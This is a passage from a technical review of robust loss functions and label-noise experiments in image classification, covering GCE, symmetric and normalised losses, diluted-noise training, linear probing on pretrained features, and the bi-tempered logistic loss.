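| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Suppose a network gives most cats a probability of 0.99 of being cats. If one cat is mislabelled "ship", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.001, the image has 100 times as much influence on training as a correctly labelled cat under cross-entropy, but only a tenth as much under MAE. Under GCE, the two images have about equal influence.

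The table shows that, because of the softmax factor, MAE almost ignores examples whose labels the network assigns low probability. It does so even when the label is correct, which slows learning at the start, when every label has low probability. The slowdown is worse with more classes. Zhang and Sabuncu describe MAE as treating every example equally, and many later papers repeat this, but it is true only of the factor of 1 above.

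Memorisation may not be the only problem with cross-entropy. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* tracked the accuracy of an eight-layer network on each class of CIFAR-10 under 40% symmetric noise. By the end of training, accuracy was above 90% for the easiest class but only about 60% for the hardest. Even on correctly labelled training images of the hardest class, the network assigned the correct label a probability of only about 0.5. The paper attributes most of the lost accuracy to the network's failure to learn such hard classes properly, rather than to overfitting. A loss with a weaker gradient on labels the network rates as improbable could make this worse, so most later designs have tried to keep some of cross-entropy's stronger gradient.

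### Mixing cross-entropy with MAE

GCE does this through $q$, which Zhang and Sabuncu set to 0.7. With ten classes, the sum over all labels then stays between 11.4 and 12.9, so GCE is nearly symmetric. With unlimited data, minimising the expected GCE would make each $p_i$ proportional to $w_i^{1/(1-q)}$. At 80% noise, this gives the true class a probability of about 0.62, compared with 0.20 for cross-entropy and 1 for MAE.

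They also propose a truncated version in which the loss is constant whenever $p_y$ is below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments), so those images contribute no gradient. Because $p_y$ is below 0.5 for nearly every image early in training with ten classes, the method alternates between choosing which images to drop and training on the rest.

Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second loss to cross-entropy instead of bending it. The reasoning is that when labels are unreliable, the network's prediction may be closer to the truth than the label is, so it makes sense to compute the cross-entropy in the reverse direction as well:

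$$L_{\text{SCE}} = \alpha\,(-\ln p_y) + \beta\,L_{\text{RCE}}, \qquad L_{\text{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln t_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, the method replaces $\log 0$ with a negative constant $A$, usually $-4$. The reverse term then reduces to $-A(1-p_y)$, which is MAE times a constant and therefore symmetric. Despite its name, SCE as a whole is not symmetric, because its cross-entropy term isn't.

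With $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and $A=-4$, a common setting for CIFAR-10, SCE pulls with a strength of 0.10 on a label with probability 0.001 and 1.05 on one with probability 0.5. So it pulls hardest on labels with intermediate probabilities, but still pulls slightly on even the most improbable ones.

Both methods have settings whose best values depend on the noise, which the user usually doesn't know. Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, make the setting something the network learns. Their loss adds MAE to

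$$\frac{(-\ln p_y)^{1-\mu}}{\Gamma(2-\mu)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At $\mu=0$ this term is ordinary cross-entropy, and at $\mu=1$ it is a constant, so only MAE is left. You might expect training to pick whichever $\mu$ makes the loss smallest and stay there. However, raising $\mu$ lowers the penalty on labels the network finds improbable and raises it on labels it already fits well. Many badly fitting labels therefore push $\mu$ up, and many well-fitting ones push it down.

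### Normalised and active-passive losses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a way to make any loss symmetric, which is to divide it by its sum over all labels. For cross-entropy this gives

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = \frac{\ln p_y}{\sum_k \ln p_k}$$

Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) is constructed so that its values for all possible labels add up to one. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy began to fall after about epoch 25 with cross-entropy but never fell with NCE. However, models trained with NCE often learned too little. In *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), NCE averaged 75.7% accuracy over three runs on clean CIFAR-10 labels, against 90.5% for cross-entropy.

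Ma and colleagues blame the denominator, because the network can lower NCE by increasing the other classes' terms without making the label any more probable. A case with three classes shows how bad this can get. If the label has probability 0.4 and the other classes have 0.3 each, NCE is 0.28. If the other classes have 0.59 and 0.01, NCE drops to 0.15, even though the label is no more probable and the network now gives a different answer. (Ma and colleagues say that the other classes' terms are largest when those classes are equally probable. They are in fact smallest then, but the argument survives the correction.)

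Their remedy is to add a second symmetric loss:

$$L_{\text{APL}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{active}} + \beta\,L_{\text{passive}}$$

An active loss contains a term only for the labelled class, as cross-entropy and NCE do. A passive loss also contains terms for other classes, as MAE does when written $\sum_k |p_k - t_k|$. The sum of a symmetric active loss and a symmetric passive loss is also symmetric. In the same experiments by Zhou and colleagues, NCE plus the reverse cross-entropy of SCE reached 90.9% on clean CIFAR-10 labels.

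Combining active and passive losses clearly helps, but the distinction between them is shaky. Because the probabilities add up to one, MAE, $\sum_k |p_k - t_k|$, equals $2(1-p_y)$, which depends only on the labelled class's probability. Ma and colleagues classify MAE as passive and GCE as active, although GCE at $q=1$ is half of MAE. A simpler explanation for the benefit is that adding MAE rewards the network for raising the labelled class's probability, but not for moving probability among the other classes.

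Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Negative Loss*, noticed that all four passive losses in the scheme are multiples of MAE, so a method meant to cure underfitting depends on a loss known for it. They build a different passive loss in three steps. They apply an active loss to the classes the label rules out, flip it by subtracting it from a constant $A$ so that it penalises high probabilities instead of low ones, and normalise the result:

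$$L_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{k\neq y}\big(A-L(k)\big)}{\sum_{k}\big(A-L(k)\big)}$$

With cross-entropy as the base, $A-L(k)$ is $A+\ln p_k$, which grows as class $k$ becomes more probable. The new loss always sums to $C-1$ over all possible labels, so it is symmetric. Adding it to NCE gives the active negative loss. According to Ye and colleagues, a network learns better with it than with MAE because it gives more weight to clean examples the network has already learned.

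### Asymmetric losses

The argument holds under a weaker condition than symmetry. If the true label is always the most likely one, it is enough for the expected loss to be lowest when the network puts all its probability on that label. Zhou and colleagues call losses with this property asymmetric. The name can be confusing, because asymmetric noise is a different concept and symmetric losses are a special case of asymmetric ones.

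The property can be checked with the asymmetry ratio $r$. When probability moves from one class to another, the loss falls for the class that gains and rises for the class that loses. The ratio $r$ is the smallest possible value of that fall divided by that rise. If the true label is $c$ times as likely as the most likely wrong one, a loss is asymmetric for that noise whenever $c \cdot r \ge 1$. MAE always qualifies because its ratio is 1, while GCE with $q$ below 1 has a ratio of 0 and never does.

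Zhou and colleagues then modify existing losses until they qualify:

$$L_{\text{AGCE}} = \frac{(a+1)^q-(a+p_y)^q}{q}, \qquad L_{\text{AUL}} = \frac{(a-p_y)^s-(a-1)^s}{s}, \qquad L_{\text{AEL}} = e^{-p_y/a}$$

AGCE is GCE with the probability shifted by $a$. GCE has a ratio of 0 because it becomes infinitely steep as $p_y$ approaches zero, and the shift prevents this. For $q$ up to 1, the new ratio is $(a/(a+1))^{1-q}$. For ten classes at 80% symmetric noise, $c$ is 9/4, so with $q=0.5$ the loss qualifies once $a$ reaches 16/65, or about 0.25.

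They tested this threshold on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network. Below the threshold, the network overfitted noticeably after epoch 20, as predicted. But it also overfitted at $a=0.3$, which is above the threshold, and became robust only gradually as $a$ increased further. That makes sense if the condition applies to unlimited data and memorisation depends on how strong the pulls are, which changes smoothly with $a$. Likewise, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* found that the sum of NCE and AUL can lose accuracy late in training on CIFAR-100.

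A loss can also fail badly when the condition holds. With 30% asymmetric flips on CIFAR-10 (15% of all labels wrong), AUL reached 84.9% accuracy and cross-entropy 79.3%. With 40% flips (20% wrong), AUL fell to 56.3% and cross-entropy only to 74.7%, although the true label was still the most likely one in every class. MAE showed a similar gap in experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, reaching 58.7% at 40% flips, compared with 75.4% for cross-entropy.

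Zhou and colleagues attribute this to underfitting after limited tuning. The underfitting might come from how the pulls change during training. At this noise rate, 7,000 images carry the label "automobile" and only 3,000 carry "truck". If the network first classifies trucks as automobiles, the label "truck" becomes improbable, its pull fades, and the network may never learn to predict that class. A network that never predicted four of the ten classes would score at most 60%. This is a guess, but Ye and colleagues also consider the unequal label counts a problem, and for noise of this kind they add a term that pushes the network to predict all classes about equally often.

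### Splitting any loss in two

Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed in 2026 that any loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a part that ignores the label:

$$L(y) = \underbrace{L(y)-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k L(k)}_{\text{symmetric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k L(k)}_{\text{ignores the label}}$$

This split is unique up to constants. It also simplifies the result of Ghosh and colleagues, whose formula then shows that symmetric noise multiplies the symmetric part by $\lambda$ and leaves the other part, which ignores the label, unchanged. At 80% noise with ten classes, the part that ignores the label therefore counts nine times as much relative to the symmetric part as it does with clean labels. Keeping only the symmetric part avoids this change in weighting.

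For cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The logarithm is the same for every label, so it drops out and leaves

$$L_{\text{unhinged}} = -z_y + \frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k$$

This is the multi-class unhinged loss. It pushes the labelled logit up with a strength of $1-1/C$ and every other logit down with a strength of $1/C$, whatever the network predicts. Each label has the same weight, so the most common label among similar images determines the prediction. Under some natural assumptions, such as treating all classes alike, it is the only useful loss that is both convex and symmetric, and convexity usually makes a loss easier to minimise.

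When all logits are equal, cross-entropy has the same gradient as the unhinged loss, which is symmetric. The logits are nearly equal at the start of training, so cross-entropy behaves almost like a symmetric loss at first. It stops doing so as the network's predictions become more confident, which is consistent with accuracy rising early in training and falling later.

MAE and the unhinged loss resist noise in opposite ways. MAE reduces the influence of examples that disagree with the network, while the unhinged loss keeps up the influence of examples that already agree with it. The drawback is that the unhinged loss has no minimum, because the network can always lower it by making the logits larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore rescale the logits before computing it. They also mix it with MAE:

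$$L_{\alpha\text{-MAE}} = (1-\alpha)\left(-z_y+\frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k\right)+\alpha\,C\,(1-p_y)$$

The factor $C$ gives both parts the same gradient when the logits are equal. The combined loss is the unhinged loss at $\alpha=0$ and $C$ times MAE at $\alpha=1$, and $\alpha$ can also be larger than 1. Splitting GCE in the same way gives SGCE, another family between the same two losses, with parameter $q$.

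*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, also from 2026, proposes subtracting a share of the loss on the other labels:

$$L(y)-\frac{\tau}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq y}L(k)$$

When $\tau=1$, this is $C/(C-1)$ times the symmetric part from Lemire Paquin and colleagues, so the two methods coincide. Smaller values of $\tau$ keep some of the part that does not depend on the label.

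## How many wrong labels can ordinary cross-entropy training survive?

With unlimited data, a network trained with cross-entropy ranks the true class first as long as the true label is the most common one. In practice, how much label noise it can tolerate therefore depends on how many training examples it has. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks with plain cross-entropy on datasets where more than 80% of the labels were wrong, and the networks still classified most test images correctly.

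### Adding wrong labels instead of replacing right ones

Rolnick and colleagues kept every correctly labelled example and added α noisy ones for each. To make a noisy example, they took an image from the same dataset again and gave it a label drawn at random from all the classes. At α = 100 on MNIST, a picture of a 7 appears about 101 times. One copy certainly has the label "7", about ten more get it by luck, and each of the nine other digits gets about ten copies. With $C$ classes, the noise rate is

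$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{C-1}{C}$$

| Dataset | α | Labels actually wrong | Enlarged training set | Correct labels in it | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 6.06 million | 660,000 | 4-layer convolutional | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 550,000 | 100,000 | 101-layer ResNet | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 7.7 million | 1.29 million | 18-layer ResNet | over 70% (top-5) |

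The sizes are correct only if the experiments started from the full training sets. The ImageNet score uses the competition's easier top-5 measure, so it isn't comparable with the other two. The 83% noise on ImageNet was also milder than it sounds, because the random labels were spread over a thousand classes. The true label was therefore about 200 times as common as any other label, compared with twice as common for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 times as common for MNIST.

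Most label-noise experiments replace labels instead, which removes a correct label for every wrong one it creates. Replacing CIFAR-10 labels until 82% are wrong leaves about 9,000 correct ones, compared with 100,000 in the diluted set. That probably explains much of the gap between the 85% accuracy here and the 42.7% that *DivideMix* reports for plain cross-entropy with 81% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, although the networks and tuning also differed. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) similarly reports that replacing clean CIFAR-10 images with ten times as many unreliably labelled ones raised a ResNet-18's accuracy, even though the share of wrong labels went up.

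Curves of accuracy against α and against the share of replaced labels therefore can't be plotted on the same axis, even after converting both to noise rates. Both can go on a plot with one axis for α and another for the number of clean examples, because redrawing each of $N$ labels with probability $p$ gives the same mixture as keeping $(1-p)N$ clean examples and adding $\alpha = p/(1-p)$ noisy ones for each, except that redrawing doesn't repeat any image.

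The repeats might have made the task easier, since a network can't fit a single wrong label to an image that has 101 conflicting labels. To check this, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST examples and drew the noisy ones either from the same images or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially identical. But MNIST has only 57,500 other training images, so this check can't have gone beyond α = 23.

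### The critical number of clean examples

On MNIST, accuracy rose steeply once the number of clean examples passed a threshold, then levelled off. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean examples at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Rolnick and colleagues report that the number of clean examples needed grows slightly faster than linearly with α, and they saw a similar pattern with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

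Simple counting gives nearly the same rule. Among $n$ similar images, the true label leads each of the others by about $n/(1+\alpha)$ on average, while chance differences between the counts are of the order of $\sqrt{n}$. The lead stands out once $n$ is some multiple of $(1+\alpha)^2$. Only one example in $1+\alpha$ is certain to be clean, so the number of clean examples has to grow in proportion to $1+\alpha$. From α = 10 to α = 50 that is a factor of 4.6, and the measured factor was 5. (The growth may be steeper elsewhere: *Supervised Classifiers for Audio Impairments with Noisy Labels* (2019) reports a roughly exponential rise in the training data needed for 85% accuracy.)

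The rule also fits an experiment with replaced labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for ten epochs, five times at each noise rate. They always replaced a label with one from a different class.

| Labels actually wrong | Equivalent α | Equivalent clean examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60,000 | 99.0% |
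| 60% | 2 | 20,000 | 97.4% |
| 80% | 8 | 6,667 | 91.3% |
| 85% | 17 | 3,333 | 84.9% |
| 90% | – | 0 | 9.1% |

If we scale up the 2,000 examples needed at α = 10, a network would need about 3,300 to reach 90% at α = 17. Zhu and colleagues' network had about that many and came close. At α = 100, a network would need nearly 20,000. The diluted MNIST set had 60,000, but replacing labels until 89% were wrong would leave the equivalent of about 600.

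However, the ten epochs matter as much as the data. At 60% noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's network lost more than half of its best accuracy by epoch 200. Zhu and colleagues' network had probably memorised few wrong labels when they stopped training, so cross-entropy would not have given 97.4% if they had continued. Rolnick and colleagues don't give a training length, which makes their thresholds harder to interpret.

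### Which noise does the most harm

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others on MNIST. They fixed α at 20, which makes 86% of the labels wrong under uniform noise, and varied a setting δ that controls how common the most common wrong label is. At δ = 0 it is as common as the other wrong labels, and at δ = 1 it is as common as the true label. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. It made little difference whether the more common wrong labels were digits the network often confuses with the true digit, digits it rarely confuses with the true digit, or digits in random order, though the random order lowered accuracy slightly more.

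This is reassuring about confusable classes, but the noise still depended on the class alone, so the result may not hold for instance-dependent noise.

Wrongly labelled images can also come from outside the dataset, as they often do when images are collected by web search. When Rolnick and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels to CIFAR-10, a six-layer network lost about half as much accuracy as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding images of random pixels did not visibly reduce accuracy at any noise level, presumably because a network can fit them without changing how it classifies real photographs.

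Larger networks tolerated wrong labels better, though one might expect them to memorise more. At α = 100 on MNIST, a perceptron with no hidden layers reached 40% accuracy and the four-layer convolutional network reached 91%. This comparison mixes size with architecture, since convolutions suit images. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer ResNet also lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four and six layers.

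### Why bigger batches help

A network updates its weights after each batch of examples, using the average of their gradients. Rolnick and colleagues argue that within a batch the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up, so noise reduces the effective batch size. They used batches of 128, which contain on average 12 certainly clean examples at α = 10 and only 1.3 at α = 100. With so few, the direction of each step depends largely on which random labels are in the batch. Their result on MNIST fits this argument: a two-layer convolutional network became more resistant to noise as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256.

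They then imitated an infinite batch. If a network could average over every label an image might receive, its loss for an image of true class $y$ would be

$$H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\ln p_y \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{C(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k}\ln p_k$$

The left term is ordinary cross-entropy on the true label, scaled down, and the right term is the average contribution of the random labels. Training with this "noisy loss" on clean labels has the same expected gradient as training with cross-entropy on noisy labels, but without the randomness from drawing those labels. The two-layer network's accuracy did not fall as α increased.

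Rolnick and colleagues explain that a larger α shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. That is exactly true only while the network gives every class the same probability. Later, the random labels make a confident network less confident. At α = 100 with ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.109 and each of the others 0.099. The true class still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't suffer. The experiment is good evidence that cross-entropy itself is robust to uniform noise, and that the damage comes from having a limited sample of noisy labels. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without bound, if the noise rate is below $(C-1)/C$.

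A smaller effective batch also calls for a lower learning rate (the size of each step). On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network did best at a rate of 1 with clean labels, but training at that rate became unstable with noisy labels. For the main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues trained separate models at rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for every noise level, and kept whichever gave "the best performance". They name no validation set, and the only evaluation data they describe is the clean test set. If they used that set to choose the rate, their results depend on tuning with correct labels, and a user with only noisy data might do worse.

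### Cross-entropy on pretrained features

All of these networks were trained from scratch on the noisy labels. Many people now start instead from a network already trained on a large image collection. They freeze its weights, run each image through it once to get a list of numbers (the features), and train only a small classifier on those features. If that classifier is a single linear layer with a softmax, training it with cross-entropy is logistic regression.

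Zhu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, again drawing wrong labels only from the other classes. They used cross-validation on the noisy labels to choose the number of iterations and the strength of the penalty on large weights, so they needed no clean labels.

| Input to the linear classifier | 0% wrong | 40% | 60% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 10.3% |
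| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 90.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels | 92.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 10.1% |
| DINOv2, a large model trained without labels | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 76.9% | 10.1% |

These are single results from one fixed set of wrong labels, but the pattern is clear. With DINOv2 features, cross-entropy loses a quarter of a point at 60% noise. DINOv2 and the ImageNet network learned from far more data than a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of their advantage. But the ResNet-50 trained without labels learned its features from CIFAR-10 images alone, and those features still give 89.1% accuracy with 80% of the labels wrong. The full *DivideMix* method, training a different network from scratch, reached 76.0% with 81% wrong.

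Zhu and colleagues' theory suggests why. They measure how much of the true class's lead over the others survives the noise, and call this the relative signal strength, κ. For symmetric noise on images whose class is unambiguous, κ is $1/(1+\alpha)$ in Rolnick and colleagues' terms. If κ has at least that value everywhere, a classifier that simply minimises its errors on the noisy labels has an excess error on clean data of the order of

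$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of examples and $V$ measures how many different labelings the classifier can produce. No method that uses only the noisy data can do much better in the worst case. (The result concerns the count of errors and not cross-entropy, but the scaling agrees with the counting argument above.) $V$ is small for a linear classifier and enormous for a deep network with all its weights free, so the bound tells us something useful only about the former.

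Fine-tuning the whole network makes it vulnerable to wrong labels again. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10N, which has the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier on features from a small DINOv2 scored 91.1%, but training the whole network afterwards on the same labels lowered accuracy to 67.4%. With clean labels, the same extra training raised it from 96.1% to 98.2%. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar weakness in Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned through small added weight matrices without any protection against noise. At 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 98.6% to 90.2%. On a two-class sentiment task, where the same noise leaves the true label ahead by only 60 to 40, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 64.6%.

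### Where frozen features are not enough

A linear classifier can memorise too if it has enough features and few enough examples. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained logistic regression on frozen ImageNet features from only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the default penalty, 40% symmetric noise reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 64.0% on ResNet-18 features and from 88.8% to 49.0% on features from EfficientNet-B0, the best of their three networks on clean labels. EfficientNet-B0 gives 1,280 features per image, so a ten-class linear layer has 12,800 weights to fit 5,000 labels, whereas Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers had about 20,000 weights for 50,000 labels.

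Wang and Zhang then kept only the directions in which the features vary most. About 60 of the 1,280 were enough to bring EfficientNet-B0 back to 85.0%, though they chose the number of directions by test accuracy. Most of the other directions had apparently helped to fit wrong labels. Adjusting the penalty worked at least as well. With 4,000 noisy training images and 1,000 clean ones for choosing the penalty's strength, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 85.9%, with no change to the loss on the labels, the features or the noise.

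Cross-entropy recovers less well from wrong labels when the images are harder to classify. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a two-layer classifier on frozen DINOv2 features of 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes. With class-weighted cross-entropy, average accuracy per class fell from 68.4% on the original labels to 45.4% at 40% symmetric noise. The features separate these classes poorly even without added noise, and ordinary moles outnumber dermatofibromas, a benign skin growth, by 54 to 1. At this noise rate, four or five times as many moles as real dermatofibromas therefore carry the label "dermatofibroma". Li and Wang weighted rare classes more heavily, which also gave these mislabeled moles more weight.

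Good features also do not remove the problem of label errors that depend on the image. On CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features, Zhu and colleagues' classifier scored 99.1% at 50% symmetric noise but 74.7% at 50% instance-dependent noise.

### What this means for tests that train from scratch

A network trained from scratch learns both its features and its classifier from the corrupted labels, and it has enough free weights to memorise them. A robust loss that beats cross-entropy in such a test may do little more than slow that memorisation. With good frozen features and plenty of examples, there is much less memorisation to slow. Zhu and colleagues compared cross-entropy and MAE on the same DINOv2 features, and the two scored within half a point of each other on every version of CIFAR-10N. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, MAE scored 90.7% and cross-entropy 92.9%, whereas the ResNet-34 that Lemire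 Paquin and colleagues trained from scratch with MAE reached 16.74%. So MAE's severe underfitting is also largely a result of learning the features and the classifier together.

How losses rank on small networks trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence for choosing one to use on pretrained features, where the choice may hardly matter. The choice can still matter when the features fit the task badly. On Li and Wang's skin images with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy was 45.4% with cross-entropy and 55.6% with early-learning regularization, which adds a term to cross-entropy that keeps the classifier's predictions close to its earlier ones. With 40% asymmetric noise, the two losses performed about the same, at 53.6% for cross-entropy and 53.3% for early-learning regularization.

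## What did the bi-tempered loss comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet measure?

The bi-tempered logistic loss is cross-entropy with two extra settings, called temperatures, that limit the influence of wrong labels. Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* with 40% of the training labels corrupted. They report 98.56% accuracy on MNIST, against 97.64% for cross-entropy, and 62.55% on CIFAR-100, against 53.17%. The larger gap, on CIFAR-100, is about twice as wide as the gaps at 30% and 50% noise in the same experiment. Staats and colleagues later tested the loss on CIFAR-100 with the same temperatures and found no advantage at 40% noise.

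### What the two temperatures do

The loss replaces the logarithm and the exponential in cross-entropy with "tempered" versions that depend on a temperature $t$:

$$\log_t(x) = \frac{x^{1-t}-1}{1-t}, \qquad \exp_t(x) = \big[1+(1-t)\,x\big]_+^{1/(1-t)}$$

The plus sign means that a negative number in the brackets counts as zero. Both functions become the ordinary logarithm and exponential as $t$ approaches 1. The bi-tempered loss uses the tempered logarithm with a temperature $t_1$ below 1 and the tempered exponential with a temperature $t_2$ above 1.

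The exponential's temperature, $t_2$, changes how logits become probabilities. In place of the softmax, the network computes

$$p_i = \exp_{t_2}(z_i-\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. There is generally no formula for $\lambda$, so the program finds it by iteration. Under the softmax, a class's probability shrinks exponentially as its logit falls behind the others. With $t_2$ above 1 it shrinks much more slowly, so the probabilities have heavier tails. For a cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $t_2=1.2$ these become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and at $t_2=4$ they are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Even if there are only two classes and one is ahead by 10, the other still gets 0.31 at $t_2=4$, compared with 0.00005 under the softmax.

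The logarithm's temperature, $t_1$, puts a ceiling on the loss, which for an image labelled $y$ is

$$L = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-t_1}}{1-t_1} - \frac{1}{2-t_1}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^{\,2-t_1}\Big)$$

This cannot exceed $1/(1-t_1)$, which is 5 at $t_1=0.8$ and 2 at $t_1=0.5$. The left-hand fraction is GCE with $q=1-t_1$. The rest makes the loss "proper", meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the actual label probabilities. GCE is not proper, because minimizing it exaggerates the probability of the most likely label.

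The bi-tempered loss is proper, which is useful if you need trustworthy probabilities, but this also means it is not symmetric. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would lead to the same noisy probabilities as cross-entropy. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues therefore can't explain any advantage the loss has over cross-entropy. Any such advantage must come from how the network trains on a limited sample.

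Amid and Anil (2019), in *Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss for Training Neural Nets with Noisy Data*, explain each temperature by the kind of wrong label it is meant to handle. A mislabelled example far from the boundary between two classes can have an enormous loss under cross-entropy, so training may distort the boundary to reduce that loss. $t_1$ puts a ceiling on the loss, which limits how much distorting the boundary can reduce it. If the mislabelled example is close to the boundary, the softmax probability of its label drops so quickly that training stretches the boundary towards the example. Heavier tails keep that probability reasonably high, so moving the boundary reduces the loss by less.

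They illustrate this with a tiny network that separates a disc of points from a ring around it. Heavier tails alone ($t_2=4$) handled wrong labels near the boundary, and a ceiling on the loss alone ($t_1=0.2$) handled those far from it. For wrong labels scattered at random, they used both. Cross-entropy gave a distorted boundary in all three cases. The pictures make the mechanism plausible, but they show only a two-class toy problem.

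The protection the loss gives depends heavily on its temperatures. For a label the network considers very unlikely, the gradient with respect to that label's logit has a magnitude of roughly $p_y^{\,t_2-t_1}$. At the temperatures Amid and colleagues chose for CIFAR-100, $t_1=0.8$ and $t_2=1.2$, this magnitude is 0.063 for a label with probability 0.001. This is a sixteenth of the magnitude under cross-entropy but eight times the magnitude under GCE with $q=0.7$.

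### The experiments with corrupted labels

For MNIST, Amid and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained for 500 epochs with dropout and the AdaDelta optimiser, which adapts its own step sizes. For CIFAR-100, they used a 56-layer ResNet without batch normalisation (a common step that rescales the signals inside a network). They trained it using stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 50,000 steps, with 128 images per step, which is about 128 passes through the training set.

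"Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences" reports experiments with up to half the labels corrupted, but doesn't say whether a replacement label could be the same as the original. If it could, 50% corruption means that 45% of the labels were wrong on MNIST and 49.5% on CIFAR-100. For each run, the paper reports the clean test set accuracy of the checkpoint that was most accurate on a validation set with the same kind of label noise.

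| Noise | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, bi-tempered ($t_1=0.5$, $t_2=4.0$) | *Difference* | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, bi-tempered ($t_1=0.8$, $t_2=1.2$) | *Difference* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.40 | 99.24 | −0.16 | 74.03 | 75.30 | +1.27 |
| 10% | 98.96 | 99.13 | +0.17 | 69.94 | 73.30 | +3.36 |
| 20% | 98.70 | 99.02 | +0.32 | 66.39 | 70.69 | +4.30 |
| 30% | 98.50 | 98.62 | +0.12 | 63.00 | 67.45 | +4.45 |
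| 40% | 97.64 | 98.56 | +0.92 | 53.17 | 62.55 | +9.38 |
| 50% | 96.13 | 97.69 | +1.56 | 52.96 | 57.80 | +4.84 |

The bi-tempered loss outperforms cross-entropy in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It uses one pair of temperatures per dataset, so the user wouldn't need to know the noise rate. On MNIST with up to 30% noise, the results differ by only 12 to 32 of the 10,000 test images. At 40 and 50% noise, the bi-tempered loss reduces errors by about two-fifths.

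The table reports accuracy at a selected checkpoint, so it shows little about memorisation late in training. Amid and colleagues also plotted MNIST accuracy over all 500 epochs. With both losses, accuracy on clean test images rose and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, but with cross-entropy the fall started much earlier and went further. Choosing a checkpoint therefore helped the cross-entropy baseline on MNIST, where the gap would have been wider if they had reported accuracy at the last epoch.

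### The drop between 30 and 40% noise

On CIFAR-100, accuracy with cross-entropy falls by 3.4 to 4.1 points at each of the first three increases in label noise, then by 9.8 points from 30 to 40% noise and only 0.2 points from 40 to 50%. Accuracy with the bi-tempered loss falls more evenly over the same five steps, by 2.0, 2.6, 3.2, 4.9 and 4.8 points.

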